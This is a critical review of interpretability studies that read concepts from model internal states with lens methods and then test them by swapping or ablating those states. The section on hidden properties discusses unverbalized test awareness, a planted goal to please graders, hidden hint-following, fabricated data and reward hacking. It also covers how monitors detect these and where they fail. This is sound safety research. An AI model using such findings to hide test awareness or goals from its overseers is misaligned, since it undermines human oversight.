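Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran a test of this kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They chose 100 photographs, selected three visible objects in each, and wrote a question identifying each object without naming it, for example by its colour or position. They then applied a version of the J-lens to the last token before the answer. A question succeeded at a given layer if the requested object's name ranked above the other two names. An image counted only if all three questions succeeded at the same layer.

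This rule is hard to satisfy without specific content. If the three names came in random order each time, an image would pass at a given layer about 4% of the time (1 in 27). If one name always ranked first, because of its readout vector or because the object dominated the photograph, the readout would be right on that object's question but wrong on the other two, so the image would never pass. A top-ten rule could accept all three objects in both situations.

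In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of images that passed was close to zero in early layers and rose sharply in the later part of the network. Huang and Wang repeated the questions with a plain grey image, because a question about something on a desk may by itself suggest a book or a lamp. The share rose much less with the grey image, so most of the rise depended on what the photograph showed.

In another of their experiments, they asked the model about a skateboarding trick whose correct name was "grind". With only the question and a blank image, "grind" already ranked ninth. Adding either the photograph or a sentence that named the trick moved it to first place. A rule that counts a concept as present when it ranks in the top ten would have counted "grind" before the model had received any evidence for it.

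Huang and Wang's results also suggest that a concept can be easy to read without standing out from competing concepts. Among the three sizes of DeepSeek-VL2, the largest put the correct answer in the top ten more often than the middle one, but did no better on the test with three objects. In a separate experiment, they trained a small network to connect an image encoder to a language model and examined it at several stages. Object names became readable early in training, but the model did not reliably select the requested object until later. A model at the intermediate stage could pass a top-k test on many images without showing which object a question was about.

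The competing concepts in this test were objects from the same scene, such as a cup and a book, and most were probably not close siblings. But one example included a dog in the foreground and a cat beside a tree in the distance. When the question was about the distant region, both "cat" and "tree" became more readable, "tree" at earlier layers, although the model answered "cat". For some layers, then, the readout reflected the part of the scene more clearly than the animal in it. As in the audio experiment with three answer options, reading the last token before the answer makes it hard to separate what the model represents from what it is about to output.

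Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, avoid both the question and the answer by reading the image itself. In the models they tested, image tokens come before the question, and a token can't receive information from later positions. The internal states at the image tokens therefore can't depend on what the researchers ask. They used more than 6,000 images in which people had labelled objects and their colours, materials and shapes. Within the region of the object, they applied the logit lens and calculated

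score = share of competing words that rank below the target word.

For a colour, the competing words are the other colours. Suppose "yellow" ranks 40th, "red" 15th, "white" 90th, "blue" 200th and "green" 350th. "Yellow" scores 0.75 because it ranks above three of the four competing words. If the state contained only the general idea of colour, and each colour had one word with no built-in advantage, the average score would be 0.5 no matter how highly the colours ranked.

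The researchers allow several words for the target and use the best-ranked one, which raises that baseline. With three equally placed words for yellow, the average score in the general state would be 0.75. They reduce this effect by training a classifier on the scores from all layers, using both colours that the object has and colours that it lacks, since an unspecific advantage would raise the scores of both. The method reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.91 in the two models, and it outperformed the other methods even on attribute values absent from the training data. These are strong results, but each depends on both recognising the attribute and locating the object, so 0.95 doesn't measure how accurately the readout separates yellow from red.

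### Hidden objects as words and pictures

An image or a recording supplies its concept directly, but in a two-hop question the model has to infer it. Answering "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" requires linking the description to an elephant and the elephant to Africa, but "elephant" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used questions like this in *Do large language models latently perform multi-hop reasoning?* (2024), an early test of whether a model internally recalls the entity that links the two steps.

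*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) reads such hidden concepts as images, using models that can both answer questions and generate images. Its method, the V-Lens, takes the internal state at one word, such as "animal", rescales it, and puts it in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then generates an image, and three other models judge its main subject. A reading succeeds if at least two judges recognise the hidden object in at least two of three images.

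The researchers wrote 16 two-hop questions and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly without naming the hidden object. They applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and, in three of the models, the J-lens to the same internal states, and checked whether the object's name was among the top ten words. The table gives the number of questions in which each method found the object. For text, it shows the most successful lens.

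| Model | Questions | Pictures, last word of the description | Text, last word of the description | Pictures, best later position | Text, best later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 15 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

At the last word of the description, the text lenses found the object in at most 4 questions per model, while the pictures showed it in about two thirds of the questions or more. Part of this gap may come from the choice of layer, which favoured the pictures. Braun and colleagues read each model at the layer where inserted states produced recognisable drawings. In BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0, that layer is less than a third of the way through the network, a depth at which Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in Claude. In Show-o2 it is the last layer, where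 we would expect a lens to show the next word. Braun and colleagues read only SenseNova-U1 near the middle, and the text lenses did best on that model.

The text lenses did much better at later positions, often at tokens that only mark the format of the conversation. They found the object in all 14 questions for SenseNova-U1, and in HunyuanImage-3.0 they outscored the pictures 8 to 1. These counts come from searching for the best combination of position and layer, an advantage that the counts at the last word did not have.

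A top-ten rule would also miss "elephant" if the word rose only as far in the ranking as "dog" did on the dog recordings. Braun and colleagues report no ranks below the top ten and no scores for other animals, so their text results are weak evidence against a specific representation.

A model can't draw an animal in general, so a state that contains only the general idea would still produce a picture of some particular animal. To measure this effect, the researchers wrote the word itself, such as "animal", into the drawing request without the internal state. On a fresh set of questions for three models, the resulting pictures showed the hidden object in 3 of 104 cases, compared with 33 for the V-Lens, so the model's default animal explains few of the successes. An elephant could still be its default for a large animal, so the result doesn't prove that the state identified an elephant. The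 V-Lens's success rate of about a third is also well below its rate on the original questions.

A stricter test used pairs of descriptions that end in the same word. "Trunk", for example, can end a description of an elephant or of a tree. A pair succeeded only if each internal state produced its own object. Show-o2 succeeded on 8 of 30 pairs, HunyuanImage-3.0 on 6, SenseNova-U1 on 4 and BAGEL on 2. Randomly swapping the labels showed that Show-o2's result was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but BAGEL's could have been (p = 0.25). The text lenses, again read at the layer chosen for drawing, did not find both objects in any of the 29 pairs on which they could be tested.

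Braun and colleagues also repeated the instructed-thought experiment to compare two concepts. They told Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while it copied an unrelated sentence, and then drew the internal state at the word "the". All three drawings showed a bicycle. None did when the instruction was to think about a rose, or when there was no instruction. The rose result shows that an instruction to think about just any object doesn't produce a bicycle. A motorcycle would have been a harder comparison, since a general idea of two-wheeled vehicles could also lead the model to draw a bicycle.

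## Readouts used to detect hidden properties

In the tests with barking dogs and photographs, researchers could check what each input contained. They can't do this when the concept is a property of the model's own state, such as whether it has recognised a test, disbelieves a statement or is concealing something. Asking the model doesn't resolve this, because the question changes the input. These properties also rarely correspond to one word, so researchers usually score a list of words and infer the state from the total.

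### Labels for awareness of a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates its own labels with a model organism, a model trained to have a known property so that it can be studied. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. A second round of training, on edited transcripts, largely stopped the model from mentioning evaluation or the sign in its written reasoning. Each prompt's label is whether the final answer contains the sign.

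The label depends strongly on whether the instructions tell the model it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the model was told it was being evaluated. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers by default and in 0.1% when the model was told it was not being evaluated.

But the sign covers only part of what "awareness of a test" might mean. The researchers compared it with remarks in the original model's reasoning on the same prompts. The sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item (rank correlation 0.42), but not where it had remarked that the user meant to test it (−0.09). On tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools, the sign was rare (6.3% or less) even when the instructions announced an evaluation. A missing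 sign is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise a test.

### A longer word list and a different contrast

The researchers fitted a J-lens to the original model, applied it to the trained one, and tested how well various word scores predicted the sign. The scores worked best at the last token before the model began its reasoning. One readout reproduces a measure from Gurnee and colleagues. It uses two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with 100 everyday words such as "recipe" and "bicycle" as controls. The other, the extended lexicon difference, uses 46 words related to testing, from "evaluation" and "exam" to "score" and "fake", and 23 related to ordinary use, such as "deployment", "customer" and "real". It is calculated as

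score = log(total probability of testing words) − log(total probability of ordinary-use words),

averaged over layers. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Test set | Original readout | Extended lexicon difference |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
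| Triggers (agent tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two readouts differ in the length and meaning of the testing list and in the words used for contrast, so their medians don't show how much each difference contributed to the gain. The full set of 22 readouts also includes the 46 testing words without the ordinary-use words, and "evaluation" minus "deployment", which does the same kind of subtraction with one word on each side. The extended difference beat all the others at this position, so neither the longer list nor the subtraction was enough on its own to reach 0.717.

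A longer list may help because it is less likely to miss the particular word to which a state gives high probability. Subtracting one log-probability from another may help because it cancels the softmax total, so words outside the two lists no longer affect the score. Subtracting everyday words such as "customer" and "app" may also cancel content that is common in any request to an AI system. However, the score can then rise when the ordinary-use words become less probable, even if the testing words do not become more probable.

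The figure of 0.717 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose from 22 readouts and 11 positions using the same labels they report results for. For the classifiers in the same study, they also measured how well 12 neutral directions predicted the sign. At the same position, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' AUCs had a median of 0.692. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose layers differently for the neutral directions, but it suggests that 0.717 is not far above what an irrelevant direction can reach.

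A high AUC on BBH can come from something other than awareness, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Lens readings at this first word, before the model had read the rest of the prompt, gave an AUC of 0.975 for the extended difference and 0.022 for the original readout, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The model has read the whole prompt by the position used in the table, but the opening word could still contribute to the 0.777.

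The WildChat result may have a similar problem. A pasted homework question will probably raise "exam" and "score" through its topic alone, and the model is also likely to add the sign to a question that looks like a test. The extended difference could then predict the sign by detecting text about tests, which would be a neighbourhood rise.

The readout was close to chance on Triggers, but the label may be partly responsible. The original model remarked on the user's intention to test it in 27% of the cases sampled from this set, while the trained model added the sign in only 4.8%. If the trained model recognised some of these tests without adding the sign, the AUC counts correct readings as errors. The other methods in the study were scored against the same labels and did no better overall. The best classifier had a median AUC of 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about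 internal states had 0.632. The paper concludes that none of the methods is reliable.

### Disbelief or confusion

Word lists can also test whether a model rejects a statement. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its instructions as something it already knew. The trained model might accept the statement, or it might go along with it while still representing it as false. To distinguish these cases, they used the count of falsity words described earlier, assuming that a model repeating something it takes to be false will tend to show scepticism internally.

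Nine of the 15 English words in the researchers' list, such as "false", "incorrect" and "bogus", mean that something is untrue or wrong, and the other six are forms of "confuse" and "misunderstand". The 35 Chinese words, which the researchers collected from the model's reasoning, range from "refute" and "fake" to "mislead" and "contradiction". A readout full of words for confusion therefore scores the same as one full of words for falsity.

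The paper's comparisons narrow down what this count could measure. The next table gives the average count per layer at the end of the tag, before the model writes anything. The single-fact models are separate copies that the researchers trained on documents presenting one false fact as true.

| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
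| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Single-fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Single-fact | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |

Each false fact in the study has a true counterpart on the same subject, so the topic is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two rows. The single-fact models provide stronger evidence, because both of their rows use false statements from the same source, but the count is about 50 times higher for facts the model was not trained to accept. The count must therefore depend on how the model treats a statement, not just on whether it is false.

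This still doesn't separate disbelief from surprise. Training on many documents about a fact makes it familiar as well as accepted, so surprise at unfamiliar claims could produce the same pattern. The controls include no true but confusing statements. Testing such statements, with separate counts for words such as "untrue" and words such as "confused", would show whether the count measures disbelief in particular. If these statements also scored around 0.5, a high count would mean only that the statement had caused some difficulty.

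The low counts after training are harder to interpret than the high counts before it. Training could have changed the model's internal coordinates so that a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked, so the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model. The results barely changed. They also placed false statements in the instructions, with and without the tag. The original model's counts were 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 outside it, while the trained models' counts were about 0.01 or less inside the tag and between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it. Training therefore reduced the falsity readout outside the tag and almost eliminated it inside. This could mean that the models accepted tagged statements or that they had learned to stop checking them.

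To compare the readout with behaviour, the researchers told each model twice during a conversation that its false fact was wrong, then recorded whether it still maintained the fact at the end. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations, the model trained to accept the tag in 47%, and a version further trained not to mention the tag in 55%. The models with low readouts kept the false fact more often, but they still gave it up in about half of the conversations, so a near-zero count of falsity words is weak evidence of firm belief.

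The readout also had mixed success at predicting which facts a model would maintain when challenged. The version with further training was less likely to maintain facts whose readouts contained more falsity words, with a rank correlation of −0.37. In the version without further training, the correlation was 0.03. The counts of falsity words were so close to zero in both versions that there may have been little variation to detect.

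### A test against the words of the transcript

In both studies, the lens's output could partly reflect information anyone could get from the text. One researcher addressed this directly with a pre-registered test, fixing the procedure before looking at the results. The test carries less weight than the two papers because one person ran it on a single 7-billion-parameter model and reported it in an online comment, though with published code. It follows the validity audit in the researcher's earlier piece, *Probing Is Not Enough*.

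The researcher asked Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions about counting, digit sums and remainders, each with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong option. Sometimes the model followed the hint, and sometimes it worked out the correct answer. The researcher discarded every case in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, so the hidden property was relying on the hint without mentioning it. All the labelled examples contained a hint, so a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting that a hint was present.

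The lens readout was a score for a word list at layer 20. The researcher chose the list using two wordings of the hint and tested it on 282 examples that used three others. The lens had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on how often words appeared in the transcript, with more weight on rarer words. The lens did better, but by less than the margin the researcher had declared in advance. If the 282 examples were split evenly between the two labels, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.056 could easily be due to chance.

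The control used the same questions without the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. With no hint to follow, a readout specific to hint-following should have scored 0.5. It scored 0.591, which the researcher described as chance, but the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 doesn't include 0.5. The lens was probably picking up something about the questions, such as their difficulty for the model, since the model may follow hints more often on hard questions. The same effect could explain part of the 0.746.

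A more favourable result for the lens was that its readout didn't depend especially on the model's written reasoning. Removing that reasoning reduced the AUC to 0.620, and removing random passages of the same length reduced it about as much, to 0.59. Several trained methods for describing internal states in words failed this test on the same model, giving the same output whatever the input.

### Words with more than one reading

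Words for hidden properties can be as ambiguous as "orange". "Reward" could mean a prize in a story, the training signal a model receives, or the model's attempt to exploit how its work is scored. In the vocabulary lists above, "trial" could mean a test or a court case, and "fake" could describe the model's situation or a counterfeit handbag.

"Absolutely" is ambiguous in another way. It appeared in the readout when a user asked an open Qwen model about its own alignment, meaning whether its aims match what people want. As a complete reply it means yes, but it can also introduce "absolutely not". The surrounding layers didn't show which meaning applied. Expressions of disbelief came first, then words of denial, then adverbs such as "honestly" and "unequivocally". "Yes" appeared around layers 45 to 52 and then disappeared. Another reader proposed asking the model the opposite question. If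 "absolutely" remained while words of agreement replaced the words of denial, it would probably be just an intensifier.

Words about concealment in a readout can come from the task or the text. In another informal experiment, a user told a Qwen model to think about sea creatures and then land animals while copying a sentence about a letter placed in a drawer. At the word "drawer", the readout included "pretending" and "concealed". These words could reflect the instruction to keep the animals out of the written answer, but a letter in a drawer also suggests something hidden. Neither explanation requires the model to be concealing anything of its own accord. Having the model copy the same sentence without the instruction, and a different sentence with it, would help separate the two explanations.

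### Forming and confirming hypotheses

An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the J-lens work concluded that the lens was clearly useful for forming hypotheses but less so for confirming them. This is partly because the two uses tolerate different rates of error. Suppose the testing scores on WildChat follow two bell curves of equal width, one for conversations with the sign and one for those without, and give the AUC of 0.821. In 1,000 conversations, 148 would have the sign. A threshold that flags 10% of the conversations without the sign would wrongly flag 85 of them and correctly flag about 75 of the 148 that have it. More than half of the flags would be wrong, which is too many for a detector. But a flagged conversation would be about three times as likely to have the sign as one picked at random, so an investigator with limited time would do well to start with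 the flagged ones.

A hypothesis can also come from a word that nobody thought to put on a list. In one of the audits by Gurnee and colleagues, the readout suggested that Claude was treating a piece of text as a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack the model. The reviewer said he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the readout included words about self-preservation and fakeness, which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. Removing such words from the model's internal state also changed its behaviour, though how to interpret that result depends on what else the removal affects.

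The audit of a model with a planted goal is a firmer check because the researchers had trained the goal into the model and could compare the readout with it. Words in the readout pointed to the hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the systems that grade the model's answers. The reviewer found this impressive because the same kind of audit had previously taken many researchers a lot of work. He also warned that narrow training may make a model represent its training topic all the time, so a planted goal could be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

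Unexpected words in a readout can also have ordinary explanations. In an audit where Claude fabricated data, the early readouts contained "realistic" and "improved". A reader pointed out that "improved" was the next word the model wrote, so those readouts may have been predictions of upcoming text. Words that indicated fabrication appeared only later. An auditor who treated the early words as evidence of intent would have correctly predicted the fabrication, but from words that may not have reflected it.

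Gurnee and colleagues also compared tools for their automated auditor. According to the review, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of internal directions without tying them to vocabulary words. In some settings it matched natural language autoencoders, which describe internal states in sentences. It did much worse at detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The reviewer suggested this might be partly because words such as "reward" are ambiguous. He was also unsure whether the answers treated as correct in this comparison were right, because they relied partly on natural language autoencoders. When Gurnee and colleagues measured awareness of tests, the J-lens and the autoencoders tended to agree. This gives some support to both, but they could make the same mistake because both rely on how the model arranges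 words in its internal space.

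## Changing the concept and watching the output

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing the internal state partway through the network, letting the remaining layers run and seeing whether the output changes. They can also use this method to test whether the state contains one specific concept rather than a related one. If a state contains France in particular, replacing France with China should produce the correct answer for China.

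### Ablation, injection and swaps

The two simplest interventions involve a single word. Let u be the word's readout vector scaled to length one. For a state h, Wang and colleagues define

h′ = h − β⟨h, u⟩u (ablation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖u (injection).

Ablation with β = 1 removes the part of the state along the word's direction, and ablation with β = 2 reverses that part. In an injection, α is the size of the added vector as a fraction of the state's length.

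A swap exchanges one word for another. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the readout vectors of a source word and a target word, v_s and v_t, and finds the weights c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes as close as possible to h. It then exchanges the two weights and leaves the rest of the state alone. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, V† is its pseudoinverse, and σ exchanges the two entries of c, then

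c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

For two words, the second formula simplifies to

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

The change lies along the difference between the two readout vectors, so any part that is the same in both cancels, as it does in the margin. The next table reuses the invented country vectors, where g is the general idea of a country and e is what is specific to each country.

| Intervention | Change along g | Change along e(France) | Change along e(Spain) |
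|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate France in the state 10 d(France) | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Inject 10 d(France) into an unrelated state | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| Swap France for Spain in the state 10 d(France) | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Swap France for Spain in the general state 10 g | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inject a random direction | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Ablating or injecting "France" changes the general content more than the content specific to France. If the model's answer depended only on the general idea of a country, both interventions could still change it, while a random direction of the same size would probably do nothing. A larger effect than a random direction's is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on France specifically. The swap is a stronger test because it has no effect on the general state. Even if France's vector were 5% longer than Spain's, the swap would move the general state by only about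 0.2, compared with about 8.5 for the specific state.

Gurnee and colleagues used two-hop questions, one of which asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its top answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions, choosing each target word at random from the same category as the hidden concept. The top answer fitted the target in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

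A swap can distinguish two concepts only if they lead to different answers. Ants and bees both have six legs, so the spider example separates spiders from insects but not one insect from another. Similarly, France and Germany are on the same continent, so separating them takes a question with a different answer for each, such as the country's capital.

Swaps also fail often. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The right answer for the target came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words succeeded in none of 48. Most failures occurred when the state had little similarity to the source word's readout vector before the swap. This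 may be because, under the simplified formula, a swap hardly changes the state if c_s is barely larger than c_t. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, since the model may represent it in a direction that the word's readout vector misses.

### The Frenchness objection

A two-hop swap could succeed even if the model never represents the hidden concept. The researcher Anthropic invited to review the J-lens work gave the example of a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might get a general "Frenchness" from the word "champagne" and separately compute that the answer should be a capital city. Adding the two would give Paris without any step that represents France.

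To see how this would affect a swap, let f be Frenchness, z the equivalent for China, k the idea of a country and m the idea of a capital. Suppose these directions have length one and are at right angles, and that the readout vectors are

France = f + k, China = z + k

Paris = f + m, Beijing = z + m.

In this account, the model's state is f + m, with no k. Swapping France for China still turns the state into z + m, which is Beijing, so the swap appears to change an intermediate step that never existed.

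On this account, the difference between France and China is f − z, and so is the difference between Paris and Beijing. For vectors of equal length, the size of the swap also depends only on this difference, so swapping Paris for Beijing would change the state in exactly the same way as swapping France for China. The two swaps should therefore work equally well at every layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap on Sonnet 4.5. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept had a larger effect than swapping the answer, and it took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This is good evidence that the model used something closer to "France" than to "Paris" before it had worked out the answer. It also counts against the simpler objection that swapping France works only because its readout vector contains some of Paris. However, the comparison of effect sizes covers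 only successful trials, which would favour the intermediate swap if success was judged by that swap.

The reviewer thought this result made the Frenchness account unlikely. But when his group reproduced the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, he found some prompts on which swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. For those prompts, Frenchness remains a possible explanation despite the result from Claude. He checked only some of the prompts, so we don't know how common such cases are.

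In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues derived the intermediate concepts without the lens. They averaged internal states over prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. A direction for France built this way should not favour Paris over any other fact about France. They split each direction into a part made from up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, almost the same as the 60% for single-word J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-lens directions in later layers. This makes it less likely that the original swaps worked by carrying an answer along with the concept. However, the averaging would not remove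 general associations with France, and a combination of 25 words could include several related to the concept.

The objection is weaker when the intermediate concept has no natural resemblance to the answer. In one such test, the model received a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat its last choice. The readout contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these words changed the answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad case. "Repeat" and "A" don't seem to share anything in the way that France and Paris share Frenchness. Running the test with a history that ends in B would settle this, because "repeat" should then lead to B.

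### Dogs, cats and animals

The audio study used all three interventions. Wang and colleagues changed one internal state in each run, at layer 24 on the last token before the answer, while the model classified a sound as dog, cat or other. The table includes only recordings for which the model gave the stated answer before the intervention.

| Intervention | Change in the answer | Recordings that changed |
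|---|---|---|
| Ablate "dog" (β = 1) | dog to another answer | 14 of 191 |
| Reverse "dog" (β = 2) | dog to another answer | 53 of 191 |
| Inject "dog" | other to dog | 20 of 180 |
| Inject "vehicle" | other to dog | 0 of 180 |
| Inject a random direction | other to dog | 1 of 180 |
| Swap "dog" and "cat" | dog to cat | 93 of 191 |
| Swap "dog" and "cat" | cat to dog | 1 of 190 |

The three injections were the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the 20 changes to "dog". But neither control was related to animals, and "vehicle" would probably have favoured the answer "other". The counts could look the same if the dog direction mostly added general animal content and the model tended to choose "dog" for any sound that seemed to come from an animal.

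Injecting "cat" at the same strength would have tested whether the effect was specific to dogs. If it also moved about 20 answers to "dog", the likely cause would be content that the two animals share. If it moved answers to "cat" and almost none to "dog", shared animal content could not explain the result. Without this control, the injections show that the dog direction can influence the answer, but they are weak evidence that its dog-specific content is responsible.

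The swap gives better evidence on this point. Adding or removing general animal content might change "dog" to "other", but it wouldn't clearly explain why nearly half of the dog recordings became "cat", so the difference between the dog and cat directions probably affected the answer. Alternatively, the swap may have damaged the evidence for a dog, leaving the model to answer "cat" as its default animal. Wang and colleagues ran a swap between "sound" and "vehicle" as a control, but they give no counts for it.

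The swap changed the model's answer to "dog" on only one cat recording, though it did affect the scores on cat recordings. At a lower strength, it moved the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores by 4.8 towards "cat" on dog recordings and by 4.4 towards "dog" on cat recordings. Since these shifts are similar, the answers on cat recordings may have changed so rarely because "cat" started with a larger lead there than "dog" did on dog recordings. Comparing the average leads before the swap would test this. Without that comparison, the final answers support a distinction between dogs and cats in one direction only.

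Ablation had a smaller effect. With the dog component removed, the model still answered "dog" for 177 of the 191 recordings. The component may still have contributed, since the concept could have reached the answer from other token positions or along other directions. Reversing the component changed more answers, but it also pushes the model away from "dog" instead of only removing the concept.

Wang and colleagues also asked the model whether a sound came from an animal or something else. They measured how much more the dog direction shifted the relevant score the expected way than the vehicle and random controls did on average. When the model named the species, this difference was 0.767 for ablation and 1.185 for injection. On the animal question, it was −0.117 and −0.180, so the dog direction did no better than the controls.

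If the dog direction consisted mainly of animal content that the model used, injecting it should have raised the score for "animal". It did not, which is evidence against a purely general reading of the direction. But we would also expect this result if injecting the direction at a late layer mostly made the model more likely to say "dog", which was not one of the options for this question.

### Removing a false answer

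Ablation can also test which word is responsible for a wrong answer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English, a falsehood about each of 25 facts, presented in five ways. When a prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for between one and four facts.

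They then took 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood even though the correct word ranked highly in the J-lens readout. During generation, they removed the direction of the false word at every middle-to-late layer, and the model answered correctly in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word or the direction of the correct word corrected none of the answers. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), and two judges who did not know which intervention had produced each answer broadly agreed.

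Some controls are more useful than others for testing whether an effect is specific to one concept. Suppose a prompt wrongly assumes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model repeats this, and removing "Sydney" from its intermediate layers restores the correct answer, "Canberra". Removing "Canberra" would make the correct answer harder to produce, so we would expect it not to correct the error whether or not the effect of "Sydney" was specific. Removing an unrelated word such as "table" leaves the idea of an Australian city in place. The missing control is a sibling concept such as "Melbourne". If removing "Melbourne" also restored "Canberra", the effect would come from something that the wrong cities share.

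The ablation may also have produced the 11 corrections simply by making it harder for the model to say "Sydney", so that it gave its second choice, which was correct. Blocking the false word in the output, without changing any internal state, would show how many of the corrections this explains. Either way, the study is good evidence that the false word's direction contributed to the wrong answers, but weaker evidence that the model was using a specific false belief.

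Davide and Collovà also trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones. It was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected no answers. They conclude that information can be readable without controlling the model's output. They may be right, but there is no particular reason to expect that removing the distinction between true and false would correct the model's answers, so this comparison only weakly supports their conclusion.

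### France and Germany

Researchers can also test a swap by applying it where it should do nothing. *JLence*, an informal reproduction of the J-lens experiments on a single Mac, tested a swap from France to China this way. The swap worked on questions about France in all three models tested. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it changed the answer to a question about France's continent from Europe to Asia. The control applied the same swap to a question about the capital of Germany.

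With the invented vectors, this control should always hold. A state that contains Germany has the same inner product with France as with any other country, so c_s equals c_t and the swap changes nothing. But if European countries also share a direction that China lacks, the Germany state has a larger inner product with France than with China, and the swap replaces some of Germany's European content with Chinese content.

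This appears to have happened in two of the three models. In the 1.5B Qwen model, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In the 9B Gemma model, "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the swap, and "Beijing" had 0.72 after it. *JLence* describes the swap in that model as one from any European country to China. In the 7B Qwen model, the control held, and the probability of "Beijing" was only about 0.005 after the swap. The larger Qwen model seems to separate countries better than the smaller one, but the Gemma model, the largest of the three, does not appear to follow that pattern. The models belong to two families, so differences in training may matter more than size.

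Testing only questions about France would have given a convincing result in all three models. A successful swap shows that the change is enough to produce the new answer, but it doesn't show how many other concepts the same change would replace. To support a claim about France specifically, the swap has to change answers about France without changing answers about closely related concepts.

The same reproduction found that swapping languages had broader effects in the 9B Gemma model than in Claude. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the question about a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. A similar swap in Gemma changed the named language and also made the model continue the passage in French. When an intervention changes everything the model does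 with a text, it is hard to tell which task depends on the concept.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Pushing a model's activations along a word's J-lens vector can make the model say the word without changing what it has inferred. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with 63 descriptions that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model had to name the concept in one version of the task and something else from the same category in the other.

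Removing the word's direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the word in both versions. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to avoid it. The early representation therefore seems to help the model avoid the word, and the late one to help it say the word. In a control test, an equally large change along the direction of another word from the same category had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The dog injections and the Minerva study lack this kind of comparison.

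The dog study is particularly exposed to this problem because it intervened in a late layer, just before an answer that could be "dog" or "cat". The spider question avoids the problem because its answer is a number, and pushing the model directly towards saying "ant" would not produce "6".

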